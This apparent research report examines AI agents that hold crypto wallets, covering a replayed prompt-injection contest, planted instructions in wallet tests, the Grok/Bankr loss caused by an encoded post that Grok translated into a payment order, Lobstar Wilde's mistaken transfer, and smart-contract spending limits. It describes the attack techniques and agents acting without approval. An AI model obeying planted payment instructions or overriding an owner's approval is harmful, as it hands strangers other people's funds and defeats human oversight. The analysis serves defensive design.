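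At a rate of 0.18%, the formula gives a 58% chance of a forbidden payment within 482 attempts, but it assumes that attempts are independent, and these were far from independent. All 140 payments came from attacks written in 24 of the contest's 790 sessions at those levels, 67 of them from a single session. One technique, making models believe that someone had already verified the recipient, produced 112 of the 140. As with Freysa, the attackers succeeded by giving the model a false picture of the situation. An attacker who has such an idea might need only a few attempts, even though others might fail thousands of times.

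Five of the 14 models made no forbidden payments at these levels, but Uchibeke argues that a good model isn't enough, because no one knows how those models would do against attacks outside the collection. Replaying old messages probably also understates the danger, since the attackers couldn't adapt to each new model's replies. But Uchibeke founded the company that develops the code check, and the contest didn't measure how often the check would block legitimate payments. Others can recalculate most of the results from the released data.

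The code check also did not block payments to permitted recipients. On 809 of the 1,293 prompts at one level, all 14 models paid the approved recipient, and the rules allowed it. The list limits who can be paid, but a fraudulent invoice from someone on it would pass the check.

*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) reports a much smaller test with crypto wallets. Claude Opus 5.5 and a Claude Haiku model each attempted ten tasks, six of which contained planted instructions. Opus went along with one of the six, a deposit into a fake service for moving tokens between blockchains. Haiku proposed the same deposit and, by its own account, tried to follow two other planted instructions before a safety filter stopped it. The researchers had told both models they were on a test network, which may have made them more careful than usual. An allowlist blocked the deposit. In a scripted version of the same attack,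 the researchers also asked a language model to judge the transaction in two different set-ups, and it approved the deposit both times.

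## Payment orders taken from public messages

A code check can refuse a payment to the wrong recipient, but someone also has to decide whether the request came from a person entitled to make it. Some crypto bots take requests from public posts on X, where an order can look much like any other remark. On 4 May 2026 one of them, Bankr, sent 3 billion tokens from a wallet linked to Grok because of a reply Grok had posted.

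### How a chatbot came to have a wallet

Bankr is a trading bot that takes instructions in plain language. A user can tag it on X and ask it to swap, send or create tokens. The *Bankr Twitter bot guide* from Privy, which supplies wallets for such bots, describes a design in which a language model interprets users' requests. Bankr creates a wallet for an X account the first time the account interacts with it directly. CoinGlass' *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* says the account's owner can manage the wallet by logging in with X.

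Grok also has an X account and replies publicly when tagged. On 7 March 2025 a user asked it to name a token to create through Bankr, according to ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok*. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and Bankr treated the reply as a request to create the token. At the time, an account had to hold 5 million of Bankr's own tokens to launch a new one. Grok's wallet didn't have enough, so someone from Bankr's community sent it the tokens, and the launch went ahead.

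Users got Grok to suggest more names, which led to at least 16 more tokens. Grok's wallet also earned trading fees as DRB's creator. Bankless reports that a user manipulated Grok over about 4 ETH of these fees. It also reports that Bankr's co-founder, who goes by 0xDeployer, then announced that the bot would stop responding to Grok. In an interview quoted in Coinlive's *Bankrbot blocks Grok after it accidentally launches 17 memecoins*, he said Grok "was not designed to responsibly manage its own wallet".

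Bankr's developers had identified the problem fourteen months before the big loss and written a block that should have prevented it. They left the block out when they later rewrote the agent, as 0xDeployer acknowledged in CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026).

### The loss of 4 May

CryptoSlate also gives the fullest account of what happened. Someone posted an encoded message for Grok on X. Grok translated it into plain English in a public reply, which read as a payment request and tagged Bankr. Bankr acted on the reply and sent 3 billion DRB to an address the attacker controlled. The attacker's post has since disappeared and CryptoSlate couldn't examine it, so the account of the post relies on what other people wrote at the time. The transfer is recorded on the public ledger.

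Estimates of the loss range from about $150,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* uses $150,000 in its title but puts the tokens' value at the time near $174,000. AMBCrypto's *AI-linked wallet drained via prompt injection in Bankr exploit* gives $155,000 to $180,000, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) gives about $200,000. At these values each token was worth between 0.005 and 0.007 cents, so a tiny change in its price changes the total a lot. The attacker may also have received less than these estimates, since selling a large amount of a token tends to lower its price.

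The attacker moved the tokens to a second wallet, sold them, and deleted the X account within minutes of the transfer. 0xDeployer said 80% of the funds later came back and that he would discuss the rest with the DRB community. AMBCrypto reports estimates of 80% to 88% but adds that official statements had not fully verified the details. The money reportedly came back as ether and a stablecoin, so the percentage depends on the DRB price used to value the original loss, which might explain the two figures. If a fifth is still missing, it was worth roughly $30,000 to $40,000 at the reported values.

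People also disagree about why the attacker returned anything. Some reports treat the part he kept as an informal bug bounty, a reward for finding a flaw. The DRB Task Force, a community group, calls the case theft and says he offered to return 80% only after the community obtained his personal details, according to BeInCrypto. If the group is right, the attacker could have kept everything had he hidden his identity better.

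### Who counted as the owner

Bankr's authorisation rule, according to a team statement quoted by BeInCrypto, was that "whoever controls that account controls the wallet". This works reasonably well for an ordinary user, because if only Alice can log in to her account, a post from it is fairly good evidence that she wrote it.

It works badly for Grok, because strangers influence much of what Grok posts. They can't log in to the account, but they can ask Grok questions, and it answers publicly under its own name. Anyone who could get Grok to post the right sentence could use the wallet as if they owned it.

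Nobody else was acting as the wallet's owner. Bankr had created it automatically, and 0xDeployer said that it had no administrator at xAI. Someone who had opened the wallet deliberately might have noticed its balance reach six figures and moved the money somewhere safer. It is also unclear whose money it was. The AI Incident Database lists holders of DRB among those harmed, although the tokens were in a wallet attached to a chatbot's account.

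Bankr also said that it doesn't hold the wallet's keys. Documentation from Base, the blockchain on which the transfer took place, described Bankr as storing and managing the keys of the wallets it provides for agents. That passage is about wallets that developers install for their own agents, so it may not apply to the ones Bankr creates for X accounts. Who held the keys matters for deciding who is legally responsible, but either way the loss happened because Bankr's software could get a valid signature by treating Grok's reply as the owner's wish.

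### What counted as an order

Bankr also had to decide whether the owner had ordered a payment. Someone who translates a request for money isn't making that request. According to CryptoSlate, Grok's reply was such a translation, but Bankr treated it as an order because it came from the right account and had the form of a payment request.

This makes it debatable which system the attacker deceived. Bankr said that a prompt injection got Grok to issue the instruction. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, an incident monitor entry marked as AI-generated, also attributes the incident to a malfunction of the AI system. CryptoSlate argues instead that a model can do ordinary work while the system around it gives its output too much authority.

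CryptoSlate's view seems closer to the truth. Chatbots are supposed to decode messages when asked, and Grok could do so with no sign that a payment would follow. According to the AI Incident Database, the user allegedly also asked Grok to relay the message to Bankr, which a more careful model might have refused to do. But Bankr could not rely on other companies' chatbots to refuse, and Bankr itself turned the text into a transaction.

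The case is quite different from Freysa's because none of the accounts of 4 May mentions an instruction to Grok about protecting its wallet. A model that always followed its system prompt could still have written the same reply if the prompt had no rule against it.

Bankr's first remedy, both in 2025 and after the loss, was to ignore Grok, which protects only one account. Any other account run by a model could have the same weakness, and so could a simpler program that reposts or translates what strangers write. A more general fix would be to stop treating public text as sufficient authority to pay. CryptoSlate recommends that the assistant draft the payment and the user approve it somewhere else. This would make Bankr less convenient, since much of its appeal is that people can move money by writing a post. Grok's wallet had no person to approve the drafts, so the tokens would have stayed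 in it.

### What the wallet was allowed to do

A spending limit could have stopped the payment even after Bankr accepted the reply as an order from the owner. Several reports say that the attacker had first removed a restriction on Grok's wallet by sending it a Bankr Club Membership token. BeInCrypto reports that this token activated the agent's full ability to make transfers. CryptoSlate also concludes that the token widened the wallet's privileges, but treats it as only one part of the permission system.

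Bankr's pages cast doubt on this explanation. Before the loss, its safety advice to developers described Club membership as raising the message limit from 100 a day to 1,000. By June 2026 Bankr was telling users that the original Club tokens were commemorative and "do not grant membership", and that they had to buy membership by subscribing through the chat. Bankr may have changed the token's function after the attack, or the token may have unlocked something that these pages leave out. The token may also have played no part, and the reports may have repeated one early, mistaken explanation.

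If the token did widen the permissions, the design had a basic flaw. Anyone can send a token to a wallet, and the owner usually can't refuse it, so an outsider could switch on the extra permissions. Bankr had already seen a harmless version of this in March 2025, when a member of its community supplied the tokens that Grok's wallet needed to launch DRB.

Bankr had some automatic checks. Blockaid, a security company, had already announced that Bankr was using its service to scan transactions and tokens. Bankr says its own security layer looks for malicious contracts, phishing and unusual transaction patterns, among other things. Such scans mainly protect users from fraudulent contracts or tokens. The transfer on 4 May moved a genuine token to an ordinary address in the standard way, so there was no malicious contract to find. However, a check for unusual patterns might have been expected to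 flag a payment of 3 billion tokens to a stranger.

### What Bankr changed

After the loss, Bankr put a stronger block on Grok's account and drew attention to three optional controls. Users can restrict the internet addresses from which a program may use their API key (the access code that lets software give Bankr orders), limit what that key permits, or turn off payments triggered by replies on X. BeInCrypto describes these controls as new, while CryptoSlate says they were already available. Only turning off payments by reply would have helped here, because the order came through X rather than an API key. Nobody was managing the wallet, so it is unlikely that anyone would have done this.

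Default settings matter more in such a case. Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* lists default limits of $500 per payment and $500 in total over any 24 hours. Those limits would have blocked the transfer, and someone who kept fooling the bot would have needed 300 days to take $150,000. The page doesn't list a start date for the limits. If they were already in force on 4 May, either Grok's wallet was exempt or the limits didn't work.

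The same page lists an allowlist of recipients, which is off by default. Under today's default settings, a stranger who gets a false order accepted could still receive up to $500 a day. This limit is a sensible compromise for a product whose users want to pay new people, and it keeps a possible six-figure loss small if somebody notices within a few days.

### Fourteen more wallets

Just over two weeks later Bankr had another breach. On 19 May it posted that "an attacker was able to access 14 bankr wallets" and that it would reimburse all lost funds. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that the company stopped swaps, transfers and token creation while it investigated.

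The two reported totals for the losses are unreliable and differ widely, apparently because they measure different things. AMBCrypto's *Bankr attack raises alarm after hackers access 14 crypto wallets* (2026) gives $150,000 as the victims' total, but Bitcoinist gives that figure as the most that users reported losing from a single wallet, and says that nobody had confirmed the total. ThreatCluster's *Kucoin Bankr Wallets Compromised in Social Engineering Attack, $440,000 Stolen* (2026) puts the loss above $440,000. This looks like the combined balance of three addresses that Yu Xian, a co-founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, had linked to the attacker. Those addresses could have held money from other thefts, and the attacker could already have moved some of the Bankr users' money elsewhere.

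The cause is even less certain. Many reports credit Yu with the explanation that the attacker exploited trust between Grok and Bankr, as had happened on 4 May. Yu's post, which appears in The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks* (2026), attributes it to a reply from Bankr's bot. The bot described an exploit "targeting the trust layer between automated agents", and Yu added that it seemed to be aimed at Grok and Bankr. The best-known account of the breach may therefore have started as the output of a language model, which could have been repeating what people had written about the earlier loss. Bankr gave no cause in its announcement on 19 May.

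Bankr ties each wallet to an account, so a false order from Grok should affect only Grok's wallet. It's hard to see how such an order would open 14 wallets belonging to other people, especially after Bankr had strengthened its block on Grok. One victim, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, said there was no sign that anyone else had logged in to his Bankr account. According to Bitcoinist, this suggests that the attacker obtained the private keys in some other way.

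Bankr's advice to the victims also suggests that their keys were copied. It told them to abandon the affected wallets, create new ones on a clean device and check their computers for malware. New wallets are the remedy for copied keys, as at owockibot, and the victims wouldn't need them if the bot had only misread a message. But Bankr may have just been cautious before it knew the cause. The Merkle reports a loss of at least $170,000 and describes encoded messages like those of 4 May, so it may have mixed up the two incidents.

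If an attacker did steal the keys, the mid-May breach was the same kind of loss as those at owockibot and Step Finance, and a better way of recognising orders would not have prevented it. Bankr's spending limits might not have helped either, because they apply only to payments that go through Bankr.

### What the payment was for

Bankr's software did not check why Grok was sending 3 billion tokens to a stranger on 4 May, because nobody had given the wallet a rule about what its money could be used for. The settings that Bankr lists cover amounts, recipients, types of transaction and a general pause, but not the purpose of a payment. The loss is evidence about authorisation rules and spending limits, but it doesn't show whether a model would keep to an ethical rule about money.

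Asking for a reason might have stopped this payment, because the request would have come without one. It wouldn't have stopped an attacker for long, since anyone who can get a chatbot to repeat a payment request can presumably get it to repeat a worthy cause too. To catch a false reason, Bankr would have had to check it against a statement of what the wallet's money was for. No such statement seems to have existed for Grok's wallet, which had accumulated tokens and trading fees because a user once asked a chatbot to suggest a name.

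## A payment made on a wrong view of the balance

Ten weeks before the loss from Grok's wallet, another agent gave away far too much by mistake, though nobody had sent it a false order. On 22 February 2026, an X user called "treasure David" asked the agent, Lobstar Wilde, for 4 SOL to treat his uncle's tetanus. SOL is the currency of the Solana blockchain, and 4 SOL was then worth about $310. The agent tried to send him roughly that much in a joke token called LOBSTAR, but it sent 52.4 million LOBSTAR, about 5% of the total supply.

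Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built the agent with OpenClaw. On 20 February he gave it a wallet with about $50,000 in SOL and told it to turn that into $1 million. His announcement, quoted by HODL FM (2026), included the line "Told him make no mistakes". Pash describes a looser brief in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, which he wrote under the name pashpashpash. For weeks he had kept the agent away from money and other people. Then he got bored, gave it the wallet, an X account, web search and trading tools, and told it to be itself and have fun.

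Soon after the launch, strangers created LOBSTAR, directed its trading fees to the agent's wallet and put 5% of the supply there as a gift. When people on X begged the agent for money, it would habitually buy a few hundred dollars of LOBSTAR, send them the tokens and repost their message with a joke at their expense. The agent intended to do the same for Treasure David.

### What the tokens were worth

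Pash puts the loss at about $450,000, but treasure David raised only about $40,000 by selling the tokens. The larger figure is a paper value, calculated by multiplying the latest token price by the number of tokens.

Even the paper value is uncertain, because the price was moving fast. ForkLog (2026), ITC.ua's *Криптовалютний ШІ-агент помилково подарував жебраку $442 000 замість $350 у токенах Lobstar* and Crypto News Australia's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User* all value the tokens at about $250,000 when the agent sent them, and at $420,000 to $442,000 after the price had risen. But SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* values them at $441,000 at the time of the transfer. Godbole (2026), in *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile to X sad story*, reports that the agent posted a record of the transaction showing $441,788. Some websites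 that display blockchain transactions value old transfers at the current price, which might explain the disagreement.

The price reports don't establish whether the agent's 5% was worth $250,000 or $441,000. Godbole wrote the next morning that LOBSTAR had risen 32% in 24 hours to $0.01099, so the same tokens would have been worth about $437,000 a day earlier. An article on the site of the crypto exchange MEXC says the price rose by roughly 190% after the mistake became public. If the agent's 5% was worth $250,000 before that rise, the whole supply would have reached about $14 million, close to the $13 million that SolanaFloor reports. If it was worth $441,000, the supply would have reached about $24 million. This makes the lower figure somewhat more likely, unless MEXC measured the rise from a low point after treasure David's sale.

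Neither figure is what a seller could have got. Small tokens often trade against a pool, a smart contract that holds a stock of the token and a stock of another currency and swaps one for the other. In a common design, the contract keeps the product of the two stocks constant. If a pool holds T tokens and D dollars' worth of the other currency, the quoted price is D/T. Someone who sells n tokens in one go receives, before fees,

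D × n / (T + n)

which is always less than D, however many tokens they sell.

If treasure David sold everything into one such pool, the pool would have needed about 10 million LOBSTAR and $48,000 in the other currency to turn tokens with a paper value of $250,000 into $40,000. If the paper value was $441,788, the pool would have needed $44,000 in the other currency. The cash available would therefore have been about the same on either valuation.

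The real sale was probably more complicated than a single trade. A single trade of that size would have cut the price by around 97%, and ForkLog reports a fall but doesn't give its size. SolanaFloor says he sold the full amount within about fifteen minutes, so he may have sold in pieces while other people were buying. MEXC says he sold only part of it, in which case the $40,000 understates what he got.

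If he did sell everything, $40,000 is also a better estimate of what the agent lost, because the agent would have faced much the same market if it had tried to sell. That is still about 130 times the intended gift. The lost tokens were a windfall from strangers, though, and the transfer didn't touch the SOL that Pash had put in the wallet.

### A forgotten gift or a misplaced decimal

Pash blames a crash. An OpenClaw agent works from the current conversation, including the results of its recent actions, and from note files that the software loads at the start of each session. It can also search those notes. When a conversation gets too long, the software prompts the agent to save anything important to its files, then summarises the older part of the conversation, a step called compaction.

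On the morning of 22 February, Pash found that the agent had done nothing for more than six hours. It had requested a tool with a name over 200 characters long, and the company serving the model rejected any conversation that contained that request. Compaction also failed because it needs a working call to the model, so Pash had to start a new session. The new session loaded the agent's personality and notes from its files, but the agent had never written down that it held 52 million LOBSTAR.

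He told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. This restored its habit of giving to beggars, but not its knowledge of what was in its wallet. It bought about $300 of LOBSTAR to give to treasure David and checked its balance only afterwards. According to Pash, it mistook the whole balance for the tokens it had just bought, and sent all of it.

The agent's earlier balance checks were presumably still on disk after the reset. According to OpenClaw's documentation, a session's transcript stores the conversation and the tool calls, and Pash says that the agent read the old transcripts. But the balance checks were not in the new session's context when the agent decided how much to send.

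A normal compaction might not have preserved the balance either. Pash says the agent hadn't recorded it because it didn't seem like the kind of thing to write down, and the agent might have made the same judgment when the software prompted it to save its notes. Compaction can also lose important information. The programmer Simon Willison reproduces a post from the following day in which Summer Yue, another OpenClaw user, described asking her agent to suggest emails to delete and wait for her approval. Her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which dropped that instruction, and the agent went ahead without her approval.

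ForkLog quotes a rival explanation from an X user called Branch, who said the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but misread a raw number from the software and sent 52.439 million. Blockchains store token amounts as whole numbers of a very small unit, so a program needs the right number of decimal places to convert them. SOL has nine decimal places and many Solana tokens have six. A program that used nine places for a token with six would calculate a balance a thousand times too small.

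Whether 52,439 tokens were worth about 4 SOL depends on the price.

| Paper value of the whole holding | LOBSTAR that $310 would buy | Value of 52,439 LOBSTAR |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | about 65,000 | $250 |
| $310,000 | about 52,400 | $310 |
| $441,788 | about 37,000 | $442 |

The supposed gift would have been over 40% too large at the higher reported price and about 20% too small at the lower one. The amount fits Branch's theory if the holding was worth $310,000 at the time, which is between the two reported values. The arithmetic therefore counts against the theory only if one of those values is accurate.

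A bigger problem is that the agent sent everything it had. If it had calculated from the price that it owed treasure David 52,439 tokens and then made an error of a factor of a thousand, the result would have matched its entire holding only by coincidence. The amount it sent almost certainly came from the balance, as Pash says.

But Pash's account also has a gap. At any of these prices, $300 buys tens of thousands of LOBSTAR, so a balance of 52 million should have looked far too large to have come from that purchase. Perhaps the agent never made the comparison. Both explanations may also be partly right. The reset would explain why the agent didn't know about the earlier tokens, and a misplaced decimal would explain why the balance looked like $300 worth. The agent would then have sent the whole balance if it passed the raw number to the payment tool or told the tool to send everything. Pash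 says that the agent saw 52 million, but he doesn't quote what the balance check returned, which might settle the question.

OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, another AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, says the agent misinterpreted the plea. The agent's own post supports this a little, since the agent wrote that it had tried to send "four dollars" and had given away a quarter of a million. It may have confused 4 SOL with $4. But Pash says it bought about $300 of tokens for the gift, which suggests it had understood the request and went wrong afterwards.

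The agent could have avoided the mistake without a better memory. The ledger always showed the balance, so the agent could have checked it before and after the purchase and sent the difference. The payment tool could also have calculated the number of tokens from the dollar value of the gift and the current price, without using the balance. A cap on each payment would have limited the loss whatever the cause, because code can check a cap without establishing what the agent intended, as *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) points out.

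### Whether someone staged it

Some people on X thought the incident was a publicity stunt. According to ITC.ua, the agent joked that the mistake was its best advertising campaign so far. Pash says that LOBSTAR's total market value recovered past its earlier level within an hour, and that the agent's wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day. He doesn't say how much of that was in LOBSTAR, so some of it may have been paper value.

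The most specific evidence comes from an X user, quoted by Godbole, who noted that the recipient quickly sold the tokens and moved the money to another wallet that already held $50,000. That makes the story about the sick uncle less believable, since someone with $50,000 doesn't obviously need $310. But it doesn't connect the wallet to Pash. Pash gave the agent the same amount, but $50,000 is a round number, and Godbole reports nothing that traces the wallet's money to Pash.

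Other facts are consistent with either a stunt or a mistake. A stunt would have cost little, because the tokens were a gift and a friendly recipient could have returned the proceeds. The agent's name is also suspicious. ForkLog traces it to Oscar Wilde's story "The Model Millionaire", in which a man gives his last coin to a beggar who turns out to be a rich baron. But people who name an agent after that story would probably enjoy such a coincidence even if they hadn't arranged it.

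On the other side, Pash's explanation is detailed and makes him look careless. He admits that he was running an old version of OpenClaw, and that he knew about the risks of a reset and still overlooked this one. He also says he suspected an attack at first. The suspicion of a stunt is unproven, and these details make an honest mistake more likely. But Pash is the main source for the crash, and he had an obvious interest in the story.

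### Why the agent was giving money away

The gift would have been odd even if the agent had sent the right amount. The person asking for money blamed the uncle's tetanus on "a lobster like you", which reads more like a joke than a plea. The agent could search the web and analyse images, but it couldn't have used either to learn whether a stranger had a sick uncle, and Pash mentions no attempt to find out. It posted the transaction with the comment "If he died tomorrow I would laugh. Please send updates."

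Pash had deliberately set the agent up this way. SolanaFloor and ITC.ua both report that he advised people building agents to leave out guardrails, avoid telling an agent what not to do, and concentrate on its personality and desires. The agent was free to give money to strangers, and he mentions no requirement that they need it. He says the habit began after it read *The Accursed Share*, Georges Bataille's book about why surplus wealth has to be squandered. The gifts also gave the agent something to post about, and the attention brought in trading fees. He describes the arrangement as running on "charity and humiliation in equal measure".

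The fees at least served the goal of making $1 million, which was the closest thing the agent had to a purpose rule. But that goal was financial and did not cover who deserved help. A reader commenting on Pash's post said they would instead have asked the agent to learn about suffering and inequality and give to worthy causes. That ethical rule might have kept the money from treasure David, but an agent that followed it faithfully could still have misread its balance and sent 52 million tokens to a worthy cause.

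The agent could be strict when paying for tasks. Later that day it offered people $500 each for small ones, such as sitting at the Lincoln Memorial for half an hour without a phone. It asked for photos or videos as proof, and refused to pay three people who submitted AI-generated pictures or images from a Google search.

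## Spending rules enforced by smart contracts

A smart contract with a daily limit of a few hundred dollars would have blocked the transfer of Lobstar Wilde's 52.4 million tokens, regardless of any error the agent made about its balance. Contracts can combine such a limit with other checks on each payment.

### What a contract can check

Before it pays, a contract can check who signed the request, who would receive the money, and which token would be sent and how much of it. It can also check the date, how much has been spent since the spending limit last reset, how many people have approved the request, and which function of another contract the request would run. The function matters because some give money away indirectly. A token's "transfer" function sends tokens at once, while its "approve" function lets another address take them later.

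Suppose the hypothetical DAO that funds open-source software puts its rules into a contract. The agent may pay registered projects in the stablecoin USDC, up to 1,000 dollars per grant and 2,000 dollars a day, until the end of the year, and at least one steward has to approve each grant. As a single condition, the contract pays if and only if

(signer = agent's key) and (recipient is registered) and (token = USDC) and (function = transfer) and (amount ≤ 1,000) and (paid today + amount ≤ 2,000) and (date ≤ 31 December) and (approvals ≥ 1)

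The agent has already paid out $900 today when it requests $800 for the mapping library and then $600 for a font project.

| Condition | $800 to the mapping library | $600 to the font project |
|---|---|---|
| Signer is the agent's key | Yes | Yes |
| Recipient is registered | Yes | Yes |
| Token is USDC | Yes | Yes |
| Function is "transfer" | Yes | Yes |
| Amount is at most 1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Day's total is at most 2,000 | Yes (900 + 800 = 1,700) | No (1,700 + 600 = 2,300) |
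| Date is on or before 31 December | Yes | Yes |
| At least one approval | Yes | Yes |
| Result | The contract pays | The contract refuses |

The font project did nothing wrong and can have its money tomorrow, when the total resets.

The crypto exchange Coinbase uses the same logic in the *Policy Engine* it offers developers. A sample rule accepts a transaction if it is worth at most 1 ether and goes to a listed address. A rule applies only if all its criteria are met. The documentation is less clear about what happens when no rule applies. In one version, the engine rejects the request, but in another it accepts the request if the owner has written no rules for that type of operation. Under the second version, an owner who limited transactions but forgot about signed messages would leave those messages unrestricted, and some token contracts accept a signed message as permission to spend.

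Coinbase's *Spend Permissions* explains that the company checks Policy Engine rules on its own sealed hardware, whereas a smart contract on the blockchain checks spend permissions. Policies can cover any type of transaction, but users have to trust Coinbase to apply them. Spend permissions cover only token spending, but anyone can read their terms on the ledger. Algithami proposes a standard "Policy Decision Record" that would let outsiders verify how a system applied its policy, wherever the check took place.

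### Allowances and roles on shared wallets

Safe makes smart contract wallets that several owners can control together, usually by requiring a minimum number of their signatures. For DAOs that want an agent to manage funds, Safe's *AI agent with a spending limit for a treasury* recommends an allowance. The owners name the agent as a spender and choose a token, an amount and a reset period, for example 100 USDC every day. The limit stays pending until the owners sign it, according to Safe's *Set up and use spending limits*. The agent can then spend up to the limit without asking them, but needs their signatures for anything more.

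Many allowances don't restrict who gets the money. Candide's *How to Enable Spend Permissions with the Allowance Module* warns that a spender fully controls the allowance up to the set amount. Zarpay documents a Solana version with a list of permitted recipients, but an empty list permits everyone. None of the fields Base lists for a Coinbase spend permission specifies a final recipient. According to Coinbase, the contract checks the allowance and transfers the tokens to the spender, who can then pass them on. A stranger who fools an agent that has this kind of allowance can still collect a full day's money.

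Roles allow more precise limits. Gnosis Guild makes the Roles Modifier, a contract that sits in front of a shared wallet and limits which addresses a role can interact with, which functions it can call, what values it can enter and how often. According to Gnosis Guild, the contract forwards only requests that match the role, and a group of signers or a governance contract usually sets the roles. A DAO could therefore let its agent call "transfer" but not "approve".

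Setting permissions this precisely takes a lot of work. *Self Audit* reviews the permissions given to karpatkey, a firm that manages an endowment for others. It shows that someone has to approve each contract by address before the manager can use it, then limit the permission to particular functions. A long list of technical permissions is also easy to get wrong, and the people who vote on it may not be able to understand it.

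### Temporary keys and programmable accounts

An ordinary Ethereum account has one key, which can do anything with the account. To give an agent a key with limited powers, the owner needs an account that runs code. ERC-4337, a standard published in the Ethereum Improvement Proposals, provides such accounts without changing Ethereum itself. The agent signs a request, called a user operation, and sends it to a waiting area. A program called a bundler collects requests and passes them to a shared contract called the entry point. The entry point calls the account's code to check each request and runs the request only if it is valid.

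Each account has its own code, so its developer can decide which signatures count. The account can also return the earliest and latest times at which a request is valid, so the developer can write code that accepts an agent's key only until Friday. The entry point applies this time window because the standard doesn't let the account read the clock during validation. Bundlers test requests in advance, and a result that depended on the time might change before the request reached the ledger. The standard also tightly restricts how validation code reads other contracts' data, so a cap based on a market price would probably have to be checked later, during the payment itself.

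EIP-7702 brings similar features to ordinary accounts by letting them point to a contract's code. It went live on Ethereum in May 2025, according to *ACP-209* (Buttolph, Schlosberg and colleagues). One of its aims is to let people issue keys with narrow powers, such as a key that can spend tokens but not ether, use only one application, or spend at most 1% of the balance each day (Buterin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024, *EIP-7702*).

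The limits apply only to the new keys. The account's original key still works after the account adopts the code (Guo and Consigny, 2024), so an owner who gives the agent that key gives it full control of the account, however carefully the code limits the others. *EIP-7851*, a draft proposal, would let an account disable its original key permanently, but some token contracts that check signatures themselves would still accept it. The code is also a risk, because it has unrestricted access to the account. Buterin and colleagues say that wallet makers must audit it closely, since few users could check it themselves.

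### Delays and extra approvals

A contract can also hold a payment for a set time, during which a steward can cancel it. The agent can't skip the wait, so the veto described at the start of the report becomes enforceable. Delays work for grants, because an applicant can usually wait two days for 800 dollars, but they would make an agent useless for trading or for paying websites.

Requiring extra signatures doesn't impose a fixed wait, but signers have to be available. A sensible mix is to let the agent make small payments alone and require several people to sign larger ones, which is how Zarpay describes its spending limits. Each signer should read the application independently, because three stewards who approve only the agent's summary provide little more protection than one.

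Some of the signers could be other agents. Algithami lists workflows with several agents as one of the main ways to connect AI to blockchains. In a treasury, one agent could screen applications, another could check them against the charter, and a third could prepare the payment, which the contract would release only after all three had signed. Role permissions could stop the screening agent from paying anyone and the paying agent from approving applications.

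The benefit of requiring several agents to approve a payment depends on whether they make different mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 5% of bad requests and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 0.25%. That figure may rise to nearly 5% if they run on the same model and read the same misleading application. A contract that counts signatures can't verify that the agents judged the request independently. Using different models would help, but perhaps less than expected, since a single technique produced most of the forbidden payments in Uchibeke's replayed attacks. Algithami also lists collusion between agents as a threat.

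### Limits in current agent wallets

Two Coinbase agent wallets both cap spending but differ in what the agent can do with the money. In the version that gives an agent a set of tools, the owner limits spending per call and per session. According to Coinbase, the agent can't change those limits or send money to arbitrary addresses. It can only pay services that use x402, a standard that lets websites charge programs for access. The version in Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI* has caps per session and per transaction, but the agent can also trade tokens and send USDC to outside addresses.

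Both versions keep the private key away from the agent. Coinbase's *Introducing Agentic Wallets* says the company also screens transactions and blocks those it considers high-risk. There is no obvious reason why this screening, or Bankr's scans, would stop a payment to a stranger with a clean record. A session cap limits a day's losses only if the number of sessions the agent can start is also capped.

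Circle, which issues USDC, offers an agent wallet with four caps, for each transaction, day, week and month. Owners who set no limits get a default of 100 USDC a month. To change the limits, someone has to enter a code that Circle sends by email, so the agent shouldn't have access to that inbox. (Many people give their agents exactly this kind of access.)

Circle's transfer caps cover only USDC and its euro equivalent, EURC. They don't limit transfers of any other token in the wallet, although the owner can block contracts separately. The caps also don't affect permissions the wallet granted earlier. If it once allowed another address to take 5,000 USDC, that address can still take the money without going through Circle.

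MetaMask, another wallet company, offers delegations that let an owner cap a spender at, for example, 10 USDC a day, according to its *Use spending limit scopes*. MetaMask's *Architecture* also advertises a guarantee of up to $10,000 a month, subject to conditions, against losses on agent transactions that it had deemed safe. The guarantee presumably wouldn't help an owner whose agent sent money to the wrong person in a technically ordinary payment.

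### The worst loss under a daily cap

Suppose a contract caps spending at C dollars a day and someone stops the misuse d days after it starts, with d rounded up to a whole number. An attacker might seem able to take at most C × d. But if the total resets at midnight, the attacker can take a full day's allowance just before midnight and another just after it. A period of d days can include part of d + 1 calendar days, so the worst loss is

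C × (d + 1), or the whole balance if that is smaller.

For a wallet with 50,000 dollars and no new deposits, this gives the following worst losses.

| Daily cap | Stopped within 1 day | Stopped after 7 days | Stopped after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $200 | $800 | $3,100 |
| $500 | $1,000 | $4,000 | $15,500 |
| $5,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 |

If nobody is watching the wallet, a spending cap only slows an attacker down. Under a daily cap of 1% of the balance, as in Buterin and colleagues' example, the amount an attacker can take shrinks as the balance falls, but one who took the full amount each day would still have 26% of the original balance after 30 days and half after 69.

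Delaying payments reduces the loss further. If every payment waits w days and the stewards cancel all pending payments when they notice the attack, the attacker keeps only what the agent ordered at least w days earlier. With a daily cap of C and stewards who notice after d days, the worst loss falls to C × (d − w + 1), or to nothing if they notice before the first payment goes out. For example, with a daily cap of 500 dollars and a two-day delay, stewards who notice after three days lose at most 1,000 dollars instead of 2,000.

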